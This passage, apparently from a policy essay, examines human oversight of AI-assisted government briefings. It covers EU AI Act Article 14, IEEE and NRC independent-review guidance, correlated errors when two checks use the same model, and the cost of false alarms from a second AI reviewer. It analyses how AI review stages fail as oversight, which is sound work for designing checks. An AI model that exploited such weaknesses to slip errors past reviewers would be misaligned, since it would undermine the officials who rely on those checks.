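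*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, version of July 27, 2026) requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must enable the people who oversee a system to stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The article doesn't address whether the two people may use the same AI tool.

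These duties don't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. A tool that briefs a minister on bus passes might not count as high-risk.

Even then, the requirement may be difficult to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act's focus on providers, since automation bias also depends on the setting in which people use a system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests don't easily cover whether oversight is effective. A seeded-error test could help, because the testers know the right answers and can count how often overseers accept wrong ones.

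Engineering standards come closer to treating a shared model as a problem. An explanatory annex to the 2004 edition of the IEEE standard recommends that independent reviewers use their own analysis tools. If they must share a tool with the developers, they should first test whether faults in it could hide errors in the software under review. The annex also warns that reviewers inside the developer's organization may overlook an error because they share the assumptions that hid it from the developers.

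However, the annex exempts off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use, and a vendor might argue that a popular language model qualifies. Another annex recommends building a separate prototype for comparison and says that two independent sources can be expected to make similar errors only rarely. Knight and Leveson's experiment contradicted that expectation. The NRC endorsed the 2004 edition, with exceptions, in *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software*. The current edition, IEEE (2025), appeared in August 2025.

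None of these rules treats two reviewers as one when both use the same model. The nearest equivalent is the NRC's guidance on digital safety systems, which warns that redundant channels may fail together if they run the same software. But this guidance is for the agency's staff, and following it is optional.

NRC staff also warn against relying solely on a published method for scoring a system's diversity, because nobody has benchmarked it. They accept that traditional design analysis can't give the likelihood of a shared software fault, so they examine what would happen to the plant if one occurred. A ministry could do a similar exercise in an afternoon by assuming that every AI stage has accepted the wrong figure and asking who would notice, and when. In the bus-pass case, the only person who might have noticed was the official who asked what the 31 compared with.

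### What separate checks cost

A weaker reviewer that makes different errors is valuable only when used alongside the stronger one. In the example above, a ministry that can run only one check should keep the first model, which misses 20% of errors, rather than replace it with a different one that misses 30%.

Adding the somewhat weaker model as a second check still takes up people's time. Suppose the ministry produces 1,000 briefings a year and 100 of them contain an error. The first check misses 20, and the weaker model catches 9 of those. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 900 sound briefings, officials have 45 false alarms to investigate. At half an hour each, the false alarms take up two and a half hours for every additional error caught. That is a small amount of time for an error in a national bus-pass policy, but probably too much for one in a note about meeting rooms.

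False alarms do more damage if the drafting model revises its text before a person has looked at the objection. In Tanveer's mathematics experiment, 3 of the 18 correct answers that the same-model reviewer rejected became wrong. At that rate, 45 false alarms would spoil 7 or 8 sound briefings, nearly canceling the benefit of the 9 errors caught. With twice as many false alarms, the second check would do more harm than good. Having the reviewer flag passages and a person decide whether to change them is safer, but that person's time then limits how many flags can be checked.

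Independent checks can also lose their funding. IEEE warns that developers who control the money for independent review may spend it on solving development problems instead, so both IEEE and NASA put the review budget under separate control. The warning is based on engineering experience, not a measured rate of cuts, but it is plausible because a separate check costs money every month and seems to find very little in a good year.

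Some cuts may be justified. In 2023 the NRC's commissioners approved, with edits, a staff proposal to let nuclear plants use risk analysis to justify how they protect against shared software faults. The proposal included an option to leave out a separate automatic backup of a different design.

A ministry that has run the seeded-error test can at least see what it would lose by dropping its second check. Dropping a copy of the first model would raise the number of errors that get through from 30 to 40 in every 200, while dropping a different, somewhat weaker model would raise it from 22 to 40. Without the test, a manager looking for savings would probably keep the copy, because it needs no second contract and almost always agrees with the first check.
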